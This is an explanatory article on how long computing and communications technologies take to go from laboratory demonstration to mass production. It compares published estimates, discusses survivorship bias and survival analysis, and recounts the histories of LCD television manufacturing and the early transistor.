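# How long computing and communications technologies take to go from laboratory demonstration to mass production

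## What the lag is and how it is measured

The lag between laboratory and mass production is the time between researchers first showing that a new device works and factories making it by the million. Microchips, personal computers, mobile phones, lithium-ion batteries and internet hardware all had such a lag. For most of them, defensible estimates of its length differ by decades because people choose different start and end events. A figure for the lag therefore means very little unless its author names both events.

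The lag matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence. The computing power in data centers limits how large an AI model a company can train and how many people can use it. Laboratories regularly announce devices, such as processors that compute with light and new kinds of memory, that would add to that power if anyone could manufacture them. A forecaster has to guess whether such a device will matter in two years or in twenty, and most of the evidence comes from past technologies.

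### Five events

Five events in a technology's history usually leave enough of a record for someone to date them.

| Event | Definition | Usual evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific principle | Someone first observes or explains the effect that the technology relies on | Journal papers |
| Laboratory demonstration | A working device or system first performs its function under laboratory conditions | Papers, patents, notebooks, press demonstrations |
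| First sale | A customer can first buy the product | News reports, price lists, company histories |
| Mass production | Factories make the product continuously in large numbers, at a cost and failure rate that ordinary customers accept | Shipment figures, factory records |
| Wide use | Products in use reach 20% of their eventual peak | Ownership surveys, or shipments plus a guess at how long each unit lasts |

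The total lag is the sum of the gaps:

total lag = (principle to demonstration) + (demonstration to first sale) + (first sale to mass production) + (mass production to wide use)

Few published figures cover all four. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found a median of 32 years across 13 technologies. They use two longer stretches, one from "invention", roughly the laboratory demonstration, to market introduction, and the other from market introduction to wide use. They don't date mass production separately, which is understandable given the available data. Companies announce products and statisticians count the products in people's homes, but factories' failure rates are usually trade secrets.

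Measuring the lag from the scientific principle makes almost any technology look slow to develop. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories built its practical silicon solar cell in 1954. A lag measured from the principle would therefore include some 75 years before there was a device worth selling. Gross and colleagues sensibly exclude this period.

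The device shown in a laboratory demonstration may lack a part that the product needs. Gross and colleagues measure the lithium-ion battery's lag from a single electrode in 1979, and the mobile phone's from a presentation of the concept. American government agencies grade such progress on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (research on the basic concept) to 9 (a product that works in its intended environment). *Appendix VIII* from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, places laboratory demonstrations around level 4. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines level 4 as the validation of a component or a "breadboard", a rough assembly of parts, in a laboratory. An honest announcement at that level may therefore concern only one piece of a device.

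Even level 9 of the technology readiness scale does not cover manufacturing, so the US military keeps a separate scale of manufacturing readiness. In the Department of Defense wording, a manufacturer reaches level 9 on this second scale after showing that it can produce at a low rate. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes level 10 as full-rate production of something that meets all its performance, quality and reliability requirements, with few design changes left to make. Both levels apply only to technology that has already reached the top of the technology readiness scale. Engineers can therefore finish developing a device before they have finished learning how to manufacture it.

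The date of a first sale is easy to find but can mislead, because selling ten units to an army does not show that a factory can make ten thousand. Researchers often compensate by choosing a later date. Gross and colleagues put the car's market introduction in 1908, when the Ford Model T appeared, 23 years after the first vehicle with a combustion engine. They put the cash machine's in 1971, although Barclays bank had installed machines in London in 1967. Both choices are defensible, but they shift the measure from first sale towards mass production.

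*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) distinguishes between the first significant prototype, the first commercial use and the first repeat production. Wind turbines were first built and used in the 1890s, but repeat production in Denmark began almost a century later. Across 16 technologies, the early period that the paper calls the formative phase averages 22 years if it runs from first repeat production until 2.5% of potential users have adopted the product. For the same technologies, the average is 75 years if the phase runs from the earliest available start to the latest available end for each one.

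Studies define "wide" use differently. Gross and colleagues chose 20% of the peak number in use, and concede that they could as well have chosen 15% or even 50%. Bento and Wilson treat 10% of the eventual total as one sign that the formative phase is over. Thresholds in the older literature range from 1% to 50%, and they are percentages of different things. Some writers use a share of sales, others a share of potential adopters, and one uses the share of target customers whom the distribution channels can reach, whether or not anyone has bought anything.

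The 20% rule is awkward too, because nobody knows the peak until it has passed. For technologies that are still growing, Gross and colleagues use the latest count instead, so the date of wide use moves later as the stock grows. Oddly, this means the car reached wide use in the United States only in 1954, with 53 million household vehicles on the road, because there were 258 million by 2014. Still, 20% is a reasonable threshold for comparing products, as long as readers remember that it is a share of a technology's own peak rather than a share of households.

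### A worked example: the liquid-crystal television

A liquid crystal flows like a liquid, but its molecules line up somewhat like those in a solid crystal, and a voltage can rearrange them to pass or block light. In a modern liquid-crystal display (LCD), each dot has its own thin-film transistor, a tiny switch deposited directly on the glass. LCD televisions replaced sets built around the cathode-ray tube, a bulky glass picture tube.

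Gross and colleagues date the invention of this kind of television to 1988, its market introduction to 1993 and its wide use to 2008. By those dates, it took 5 years to reach the market and another 15 to come into wide use. The total of 20 years is the shortest lag in their survey.

The end date is reliable to within about a year. The estimate of sets in use is based on shipment figures and an assumed lifespan of 3 to 10 years per set. It peaks at between 655 million and 1.8 billion sets in 2016, the last year of the data, and passes 20% of that peak between 2007 and 2009. Sales figures point to the same period. The Register (2008) reported that LCD sets first outsold tube sets in the last quarter of 2007, with 47% of the market to 46%. Widescreen Review's *Global Flat Panel TV Revenues Fall For First Time Ever In Q4'08* (2009) reported that 2008 was the first full year in which they did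 so, with 105 million sold.

The date of market introduction is much less reliable. It comes from a chart of market shares that begins in 1990, and several products came earlier. A Japanese firm in the Seiko group, now Epson, presented a color panel with thin-film transistors in May 1983 and had a two-inch pocket television on sale by August 1984, according to Epson's *ET-10*. The company's target was 30,000 sets each in Japan and the United States within six months, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). The first sale therefore came four years before the supposed invention and only 15 months after the panel's announcement. Even the first wall-mounted set came before 1993, though the sources differ on the year. Sharp's *At Last, the Wall-Mount LCD TV* gives 1991, ETHW (2013), a wiki of engineering history, gives 1990, and *Scanning the Issue* (Kawamoto, Shieh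 and Jang, 2007) gives 1992.

The 14-inch panel that Sharp made in 1988 was a larger version of a product people could already buy. Sharp was mass-producing 3-inch panels and had been selling a television with one, at no profit, since June 1987. Its engineers wanted to know whether the technology could reach 14 inches, the best-selling size of tube television in Japan. According to the history at ETHW, they ran panels through the 3-inch production line whenever it was idle, from August 1987 to February 1988, and got four good ones. They had no money for new driver chips, so they used some designed for a 4-inch screen, ran them at about double their intended speed and cooled them with a fan. The result was a prototype, as Sharp's *World's First 14-Inch Color TFT LCD* calls it, and it persuaded large electronics companies to start manufacturing such panels.

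Counting from the first liquid-crystal displays gives a very different lag of 40 years, from 1968 to 2008. The American company RCA showed the displays to the press in New York on 28 May 1968, and an RCA vice president talked of future pocket televisions (Weber, 2018, *David Sarnoff, Display Industry Visionary*). The work began in 1962, when an RCA researcher saw the effect in a material that he had to heat to more than 100 °C. By 1966 the company's chemists had mixtures that worked at room temperature.

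The 1968 displays, however, lacked the transistors that a television needs at each of its thousands of dots. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, chip manufacturing in the late 1960s could not deliver even a prototype. In the early 1970s, the electronics company Westinghouse drove a small panel with thin-film transistors, but they were made of cadmium selenide, which deteriorates quickly. Jones (2018) reports in *The fiftieth anniversary of the liquid crystal display* that physicists at the University of Dundee solved the problem by making transistors from amorphous silicon, a form of silicon that manufacturers can lay down on glass, and that by about 1980 a British military laboratory had used them to drive a display. Jones also records that several speakers at the anniversary meeting disputed whether 1968 was the beginning.

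| Event that starts the clock | Year | Years to wide use in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of liquid crystals | 1888 | 120 |
| RCA researcher sees the display effect | 1962 | 46 |
| RCA shows displays to the press | 1968 | 40 |
| Amorphous-silicon transistors drive a display | about 1980 | 28 |
| Seiko group announces a color television panel | 1983 | 25 |
| First sale of a color pocket television | 1984 | 24 |
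| Sharp's 14-inch prototype | 1988 | 20 |

The right row depends on what one wants to predict. The row with 1988 and 20 years is the better guide for a larger or better version of a product that factories already make. A newly announced laboratory device that still lacks an essential component is much more like the display of 1968. Nobody at RCA could have known then that the missing component would be a transistor made of a material regarded at the time as an insulator.

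### How a chip gets made and sold

Sharp's engineers had expected trouble at 14 inches. Their factory made twenty 3-inch panels on one sheet of glass, but a 14-inch panel needed the whole sheet, and its longer wires were more likely to break. From the failure rate of the small panels, the team predicted that a large one would not work under the existing design rules. This reasoning applies equally to chips. The team split each dot into four and fed every line from both ends, so a single break no longer spoiled the picture.

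Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip by describing its circuits in software, simulating them, and laying out billions of transistors. The layout follows the rules of one process generation, the complete manufacturing recipe that a fab (a chip factory) offers under a name such as "3-nanometer". Designing a large processor can take several years. Tape-out is the moment when the company sends the finished design to the fab, which often belongs to another firm, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The fab turns the design into a set of masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.

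The fab then builds many copies of the chip at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it, add or remove material according to the pattern, and repeat the process for the next layer. This takes many hundreds of steps, and a wafer typically spends months in the fab. If the first chips contain a design error, the engineers correct it, order new masks and wait again.

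Specks of dust and small flaws in the layers ruin some of the chips on every wafer. Yield is the share that work. A simple model assumes that defects land at random and gives

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Take some invented but realistic numbers: a large AI processor of 8 square centimeters, 60 to a wafer, on wafers that cost 18,000 dollars each. With 0.15 defects per square centimeter the yield is 30%, which means 18 good chips at 1,000 dollars apiece. If the fab gets defects down to 0.05, the yield rises to 67%, and 40 good chips cost 450 dollars each. A phone chip of one square centimeter would barely notice the difference (86% against 95%). Much of the time between a fab's first working chips and mass production goes into bringing D down, and big chips suffer most from the wait.

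Machines test each chip on the wafer, then saw the wafer up. Designers include spare sections, so manufacturers can often save a chip with a few dead sections by switching those off, much as Sharp did with its divided dots. Packaging then joins the good chips to each other, to memory and to a circuit board. For AI processors, packaging is itself a demanding manufacturing process, with its own factories and yield. After more tests, server makers build the packaged processors into machines, and data centers install them.

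Any new chip involves more than one lag. A new kind of transistor is demonstrated in the laboratory years before a fab offers a process generation that includes it. A new design on an existing process generation takes only the time from initial design through tape-out to delivery.

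## How long the lag is across many technologies, and whether it is shrinking

Researchers typically find that successful technologies took two to four decades to go from the laboratory to wide use, with about half of that time passing before the first sale. These figures are less useful for forecasting than they look, because the researchers almost always left out technologies that failed. New products now reach other countries much sooner than they used to, but there is much weaker evidence that the time between invention and first sale has shortened.

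### The main estimates

In a survey of 13 technologies by Gross and colleagues, the median lag was 32 years. That was the figure for the compact fluorescent light bulb, which dates from 1976 and came into wide use in Britain in 2008. The others ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. A technology that leaves the laboratory quickly may still spread slowly. The bulb was on sale after 5 years but took another 27 to come into wide use, while the videocassette recorder took 19 years to reach the market and 8 more to spread. Across all 13 technologies, the median was 18 years for each stage. (The medians of two stages need not add up to the median of the whole.) Consumer products were somewhat faster, at 12 years to reach the market and 15 to spread, the same as the lithium-ion battery. The mobile phone took 13 and 16.

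Gross and colleagues also sort their technologies into groups. The median time from invention to wide use is 27 years for products that replace existing ones, 35.5 years for consumer products that created new markets, and 43 years for ways of generating electricity. The gap between the first two groups is a weak basis for forecasting, because it comes from only nine products and depends entirely on how the car is classified, which is debatable. Gross and colleagues class the car as a new kind of product but acknowledge that it could be called a replacement for the horse. If it is counted as a replacement, the medians become 28 years for replacement products and 27 for new ones.

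Bento and Wilson give better evidence that replacements are faster. Among the 16 energy technologies they studied, those that could readily substitute for an existing one had shorter formative phases, other things being equal. Neither unit size nor initial cost explained the differences in length.

*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) gives a much longer estimate of the wait before the first sale. It covers 30 consumer and industrial products introduced in the United States over 150 years. According to Bento and Wilson's summary of the results, an average of 30 years passed between invention and first sale, and another 14 before sales began to climb steeply.

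Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, examined 32 household durables in the same country, from refrigerators to video games, and found an average lag of only 8.3 years and a median of 7. The lag was zero for the electric carving knife, 23 years for the dishwasher, and 13 years each for the personal computer and the cellular phone. These results differ from Agarwal and Bayus's mostly because the two studies define the lag differently. Kohli and colleagues measure from the last patent filed before launch, when the product was more or less finished, to the point when sales were large enough for someone to keep records of them, so they leave out much of the time spent turning an invention into a finished product. Eight years is a reasonable starting estimate for a company with a finished design, but far too optimistic for a laboratory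 with a first working device.

People in the computer industry often quote a figure of 20 years. Bill Buxton, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008) that computing technologies typically take that long to get from inception to a billion-dollar industry, and that 30 years is not unusual. He took this from a National Research Council chart that follows fields such as relational databases and local area networks from university and company laboratories to the market. His own example was the computer mouse. Two engineers built the first one around 1965, a computer with a mouse went on sale 15 years later, in 1980, and mice became ubiquitous another 15 years after that, with Windows 95. Buxton concluded that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next 10 years is already at least 10 years old.

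Other people's 20-year estimates may cover different stages of development from Buxton's. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks allows 10 to 20 years just for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He then allows 20 years or more for finished software to spread, although copying software costs nothing. Together, Brooks's stages add up to a much longer lag than Buxton's.

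In 1995 the materials scientist Tom Eagar argued in MIT's *Technology Review* that new materials take about 20 years to go from discovery to commercial use, and gave nine examples from the mid-nineteenth century to the late twentieth. Nine selected examples cannot show that 20 years is normal, and faster ones are easy to find. Researchers discovered the neodymium magnet in 1984, and manufacturers were producing it by 1986. A lead-free solder of tin, silver and copper, invented in 1994, was the worldwide standard for electronics by 2006. These two cases are also hand-picked, and both materials met a need that manufacturers already had.

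| Source | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | Invention | Wide use (20% of peak) | Median 32 |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 US products | Invention | First sale | Average 30 |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 US products | First sale | Sales take off | Average 14 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 US household durables | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | Average 8.3 |
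| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies | First repeat production | 2.5% of potential users | Average 22 |
| Buxton | Computing fields on one chart | First inception | Billion-dollar industry | Typically 20 |
| Eagar | 9 materials | Discovery | Commercial use | About 20 |

### Technologies that never arrive

These samples contain hardly any failures. The National Research Council's chart covers fields that became successes. According to *The Long Nose of Innovation*, a post by the Computing Research Association, the original 1995 chart showed nine billion-dollar sectors that had benefited from federally funded research, and a 2003 revision added ten more. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded commercially, partly because good data existed for them. Kohli and colleagues did the same, and explain that data on failures are harder to find. *What Causes Markets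 To Take Off?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Agarwal and Bayus's sample of 30 products as ones that led to successful new markets.

Statisticians call the resulting error survivorship bias. A sample of successful technologies can show how long they took to succeed, but not how likely they were to succeed. For a related reason, Bento and Wilson warn readers not to use their results to predict what a new technology will do. Some of their measures require a technology's completed history.

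Suppose laboratories demonstrate ten technologies in the same year. Four reach the market, after 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, and six never do. A historian who studies only the four successes finds an average of 17.5 years from demonstration to first sale. Only three of the ten technologies go on sale within 20 years, a 30% chance, but someone who reads that history might well conclude that a newly demonstrated device will probably do so.

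| Years since demonstration | On the market | Still in the laboratory | Chance that one still in the laboratory ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 33% |
| 15 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 14% |
| 25 | 4 | 6 | 0% |

The right column matters when someone calls a technology overdue. In this example, a device still in the laboratory after 15 years is less likely to reach the market than it was on the day it was demonstrated. A real device might have improved a great deal in those 15 years, which would be a good reason to expect more of it, but the passing of time alone is not a good reason.

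While a technology has yet to reach the market, nobody can tell whether it has failed or is merely slow. If the historian surveys the same ten technologies after 18 years, two are on the market, with an average lag of 12.5 years. The other eight are what statisticians call right-censored, meaning that their lags have begun but the data end before the lags do. Leaving them out makes the average lag 5 years shorter than the one the historian will find by repeating the survey after 25 years.

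*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured how long it took for research papers on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, to be first cited in a US patent. The average was about 7.5 years among all papers that had been cited, but 10.4 years among those from before 2000, which had had more time to collect citations. Newer papers were not necessarily being cited sooner, because the average left out those that had not yet been cited, including the ones that would take longest.

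The LED light is another unfinished case in Gross and colleagues' survey. They give it a lag of 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, but 2016 is when their data end. LEDs then made up 0.6% of the light bulbs in British homes, so 24 years is a minimum. Because the overall figure is a median, it stays at 32 years as long as LED lights reached wide use by 2024.

There is a standard remedy, called survival analysis. Instead of averaging the finished cases, the researcher asks in each year what share of the technologies still waiting arrive in that year. This share is called the hazard. In the invented example it is 1/10 in year 10 and 1/9 in year 15, and zero in the years around them. The share still waiting after year 15 is therefore

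(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/9) = 9/10 × 8/9 = 80%

and the chance of arriving within 15 years is 20%. A historian who uses this method in year 18 gets the right answer without knowing what will happen to the other eight technologies, because they count among those waiting for as long as anyone has watched them.

In *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues applied models of this kind to companies that received their first orders from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, between 1995 and 2008. Working for CERN made a company more likely to file its first patent, but the effect took five to eight years to appear. This delay, which they call the "gestation lag", ends with a patent application, some time before there is a product. They distinguish it from the "application lag" between the end of a research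 project and its commercial use.

To do the same for laboratory demonstrations, researchers would need a list of demonstrations drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. None of the studies in the first table started from such a list. Patent citations give a rough idea of how much research never reaches industry. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited 20% of the papers from four leading conferences on human-computer interaction. The share was 25% in computer vision, 11% in language processing, 5% in artificial intelligence more broadly and about 1.5% for science as a whole. These percentages are not success rates, because some research reaches industry without a citation and some patents never become products. But they suggest that a historian who starts with successful products sees only a small and unusual part of what laboratories produce.

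### Has the wait before the first sale become shorter?

The claim that technology moves faster than it used to could refer to any of several intervals, including the one between when an invention becomes feasible and when it appears. The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of 166 inventions could have appeared earlier. According to *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, most could not. The airplane, for example, needed an engine with enough power for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Potter's result suggests that inventors use new possibilities fairly quickly, but it is not evidence about the lag between laboratory and factory, which starts only once the invention exists.

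The time between scientific papers and the patents that cite them appears to have grown. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that put the average delay across science at about 8 years in the 1990s and about 15 by 2018. They found a similar rise in human-computer interaction, from a median of around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014, with an average of 10.5 years over the whole period. The average was 10 years for papers in computer vision, 13 in language processing and 17 in artificial intelligence.

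They measured these delays backward, from each patent to the papers it cites, because nobody can know which recent papers a future patent will cite. This avoids the problem of unfinished cases, but it limits how long the delays can be in a young field. Their collection of papers starts in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could not cite a paper in it that was more than nine years old. Some of the increase was therefore inevitable as the field aged. Another part may come from a drop in inventors' citations of their own papers, from around 20% of the total to 5%. Inventors cite their own papers much sooner (within 6.3 years, against 14.6 for everyone else in 2018).

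Neither point explains the rise across science as a whole, where old papers were always plentiful. Inventors may now be slower to pick up new research, or old papers may have become easier to find, which would lead patents to cite older work even if nothing had slowed down. Either way, these figures don't support the idea that research now reaches industry faster.

Kohli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and the length of the next interval, from finished invention to substantial sales. The launches run from the vacuum cleaner in 1908 to the cellular phone and the CD player in 1983, a period when many people thought progress was accelerating. The sample can't show whether the interval has changed since then.

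The best evidence that the lag has shortened is in Gross and colleagues' data, although they don't make this argument themselves. All seven of their technologies that date from before 1960 took at least 18 years to get from invention to market introduction, while all six later ones took 13 years or less. This comparison doesn't depend on any guess about how far a product will eventually spread.

However, the two groups contain very different technologies. Four of the seven older ones generate electricity, while none of the newer ones do, and five of the six newer ones are replacement products. The newer group also includes the LCD television, whose 5-year wait is unreliable because its supposed invention came after the first sale.

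Even with perfect dates, this kind of survey would favor recent technologies that reached the market quickly. Gross and colleagues looked for products already in wide use, and their data mostly end around 2016. Their sample could therefore include a device from 1950 that took 35 years to reach the market, but not one from 1990 that took as long. Testing whether the lag has shortened would require comparing similar technologies from different decades and giving each group the same number of years to reach the market.

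### Has the spread after the first sale become faster?

Gross and colleagues note that the more recent products they studied seem to have spread faster, but they would want a larger sample before believing it. They also note that when a product is still growing, using its latest count in place of its unknown peak can make its spread look faster than it is.

Measuring a product before its use has peaked makes its adoption look faster than it was. The number of cathode-ray televisions in the United States peaked in the mid-1990s at more than 215 million, so the threshold for wide use, 20 percent of the peak, was 43 million, which Americans reached in 1956. A researcher in 1957 would have taken the 47 million sets then in use as the peak and set the threshold at 9.4 million, which American homes had passed years earlier. For the same reason, comparing an obsolete product with one that is still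 growing makes the newer one look faster.

Researchers who use a more sophisticated method can run into the same difficulty. Kohli and colleagues fitted their sales figures to the Bass model, a standard formula for the spread of a new product:

share of remaining customers who buy this year = p + q × (share who have already bought)

Here p stands for people's readiness to buy a product that nobody else has, and q for the influence of existing owners. The formula implies that sales peak after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years, when about half of the eventual buyers have bought. Kohli and colleagues used cellular phone sales from 1984 to 1992 to estimate p at 0.00092 and q at 0.496, which puts the peak 12.7 years after the start, in 1996 or 1997. Gross and colleagues later found that the United States did not reach 20% of its peak number of mobile phones in use until 1999. Nobody could have seen from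 the sales figures in 1992 how large the market would become. Kohli and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable early in a product's life.

They also report that later products reached peak sales sooner, with a correlation of −0.61 between the year of launch and the number of years to peak. This correlation probably exaggerates the trend, because it leaves out four of the 32 products, which had not yet peaked when the data ended in 1992. These were the videocassette recorder, the CD player, the personal computer and the cellular phone, all launched in 1975 or later. The four had waited longer for substantial sales than any other electronic product in the sample, and products with a long wait generally took a long time to peak as well (a correlation of 0.68). Earlier work that Kohli and colleagues cite had found no decrease in the time from launch to peak.

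There is much better evidence that new technologies now reach other countries sooner. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) followed 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It plotted the logarithm of each technology's use against time and found that the curves for different countries have much the same shape. A country's curve lies further to the right if it adopts the technology late, and lower if it uses little of it. This made it possible to estimate separately when each technology arrived in a country and how intensively people there then used it. On average, a technology arrived 42 years after its invention.

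| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until arrival in a country |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Synthetic fiber | 1931 | 29 |
| Oxygen furnace (for making steel) | 1950 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Missing data from countries that had not yet adopted the newer technologies could explain part of this decline. The internet was too new for a 2017 paper to record a 50-year lag, and its average comes from only 42 countries. The oxygen furnace is more convincing evidence of a decline because countries had decades in which to adopt it late, yet 90% of its estimated lags are 24 years or less, compared with 92 years or less for the telephone. The gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries has also narrowed. Comin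 (2016) writes that cellphones and the internet reached both within a very few years.

The cellphone's 14-year lag also shows that most of the remaining delay comes before a product goes on sale. Comin and Mestieri count from 1973, and Gross and colleagues date the phone's market introduction in the United States to 1983, ten years later. The average country in the sample followed only about four years after that. Faster shipping, trade and communication can shorten those last four years, but they do little to help engineers make the first device work outside the laboratory.

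Even after a technology arrives in poorer countries, people there tend to use it less than people in rich countries do. Outside the rich countries that Comin and Mestieri call Western, the average intensity of use was 47% of the Western level, after allowing for the effect of income on demand. This gap is wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago.

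## The transistor and the first microchips

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a working transistor in December 1947. Because the original was very hard to copy, the transistors that factories were making by the million ten years later had a different structure. The transistor and two later devices, the integrated circuit and the metal-oxide transistor, each took between about 6 and 11 years to go from laboratory demonstration to mass production. The integrated circuit, or microchip, puts several transistors and their connections on a single piece of silicon, and the metal-oxide transistor is the kind used in nearly all of today's chips.

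### From the razor blade to the pocket radio

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can work as an amplifier or a switch. In the 1940s vacuum tubes did both jobs, but they were bulky and often burned out. The Bell Labs physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a replacement from germanium, a semiconductor. Brattain cemented gold foil onto a plastic wedge and slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*. This left two contacts separated by about the thickness of a sheet of paper, which a spring pressed against a piece of germanium. On 16 December 1947 the assembly amplified a signal about 100 times, if Brattain wiggled it just right.

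Bell's engineers developed this into the point-contact transistor, which had two fine wires pressing on the crystal inside a metal case. By mid-1949 they had made more than 3,700 of the first rugged version, according to the Semiconductor Museum's *First 2N Germanium Transistors Volume 1 Preservation Collection Fact Sheet*, largely for colleagues who wanted to test them and design circuits. AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, began commercial production in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in October 1951, according to ETHW's *Transistor Manufacturing, 1951*. The Computer History Museum puts the plant's output that year at 6,000 transistors, which was hardly mass production.

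No two point-contact transistors came out quite alike. Workers had to position the contacts by hand (AnubisTTP, 2023, *Western Electric 1729 Point Contact Transistor*). They then sent a current through a contact, a step called forming. This drove impurities into the germanium and altered its crystal structure, according to the Museum of Technology's *A Brief history of the Point Contact Transistor*. Small differences in the wire, its position or the current could therefore produce a different transistor.

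IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* examines Bardeen's 1956 Nobel lecture and suggests that even the inventors may not have fully understood their device. When Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues built replicas for the transistor's 75th anniversary, they had to rediscover how to form the contacts (*Echoes of the Past*, 2023). Factories need instructions that give the same result every time, without a skilled physicist adjusting each device until it works.

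Better germanium removed one source of variation. Traces of impurity change how well germanium conducts, and ordinary germanium consists of many small crystals whose boundaries disturb the current. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) dates the solutions to both problems to 1950. In zone refining, a heater moves slowly along a germanium bar, melting a narrow band as it goes. Most impurities stay in the molten band and move with it to one end of the bar, which the operator cuts off. To grow a single crystal, the operator dips a small seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly draws it out, and the melt solidifies around the seed in one continuous pattern.

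The junction transistor, which Bell announced in 1951, eliminated the delicate point contacts. William Shockley, who led the research group, had conceived it in 1948. It has three layers within one crystal, each with its own dose of impurities, and the boundaries between the layers control the current. Manufacturers could form the layers by adding impurities as the crystal grew, which made the transistors more uniform. According to Bell's announcement in SMECC's *Grown Junction Transistors*, the device could also run on about a millionth of a watt, while a tube ordinarily used a full watt. The point-contact type was faster, which is partly why it stayed in production until 1966, according to an extract on the history site Bunk.

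The first consumers to buy transistors wanted small devices that used little battery power, and would pay extra for them. In 1952 Sonotone sold a hearing aid with one transistor and two tubes for $229.50, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. In 1953 a rival released an all-transistor model with three transistors from Raytheon, an established tube maker. These were the first type of transistor to be mass-produced. By 1954, 97% of hearing aids used only transistors. The Regency pocket radio followed in October 1954 at $49.95, with four transistors from Texas Instruments. It sold more than 100,000 units, which required over 400,000 transistors.

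### Silicon and the planar process

Germanium transistors work poorly when they get hot. Silicon ones tolerate a wider range of temperatures, which made them attractive for missiles and aircraft, but silicon was harder to purify. Texas Instruments was selling silicon transistors in 1954. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* lists one at $23.95, compared with $3.56 for a germanium transistor.

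Silicon transistors became cheap after Jean Hoerni, at the California company Fairchild, developed the planar process, which Spencer and Seitz date to 1960. Workers heat a silicon wafer until a glassy layer of silicon dioxide forms on it, then use a photographic pattern to etch tiny windows in the oxide. Impurities diffuse into the silicon through the windows and create the transistor's layers. The oxide stays on and protects the boundaries between these layers, which earlier designs left exposed to dirt and moisture. One wafer yields many transistors at once, all with their connections on the same flat surface. Germanium is unsuitable for this process because its oxide dissolves in water.

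Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, give these figures for US sales:

| Year | Silicon transistors (millions) | Average price | Germanium transistors (millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.0 | $17.81 | 27.7 | $1.85 |
| 1960 | 8.8 | $11.27 | 119.1 | $1.70 |
| 1963 | 50.6 | $2.65 | 249.4 | $0.69 |
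| 1965 | 274.5 | $0.86 | 333.6 | $0.50 |

Silicon transistors fell in price much more steeply than germanium ones, which Langlois and Steinmueller attribute to the planar process. The figures could also mean that the process mattered mainly because it let manufacturers expand production so quickly. From 1957 to 1965, each doubling of annual sales went with a price drop of about 31% for silicon and almost exactly the same for germanium. Silicon's price fell further because its sales doubled eight times, while germanium's doubled fewer than four times.

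### Bell's licenses

AT&T licensed the transistor to other companies. The US government had been suing to break up AT&T since 1949, and managers were reluctant to draw attention to its market power by charging a lot for licenses. Some engineers also wanted outside help. One of them, Jack Morton, later recalled that Bell could not have made all the technical contributions alone.

In September 1951 about 300 scientists and engineers attended a symposium at Bell Labs. They learned what a transistor could do but not much about how to build one, according to PBS's *Sharing the Technology*. An engineer who was there recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell kept its processing secrets for companies that took a license. Licensees paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. In April 1952 Bell gave a nine-day course that covered manufacturing. Estimates of the number of licensees range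 from 26 to 40.

Some licensees reached the market quickly. RCA was selling transistors by May 1953, according to EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, and Sony, which took a license in 1953, was selling radios in the United States by March 1955. But RCA had been developing its own prototypes since 1948, so its speed was not due to the license alone. Knowing how to make a transistor also didn't guarantee a product. Engineers at Hughes Aircraft spent months successfully copying an existing transistor but never put it into production. McMahon concludes in *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking* that by the time a company has copied someone else's device, a newer technology has probably made it obsolete.

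*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) is the best attempt to measure the effect of the licensing. It compares later citations of Bell's transistor patents with citations of other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, Bell's patents gained extra citations equal to about 135% of the comparison group's average. Young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Citations did not jump again after 1956, when a legal settlement made the patents free, which suggests that access and training mattered more than price.

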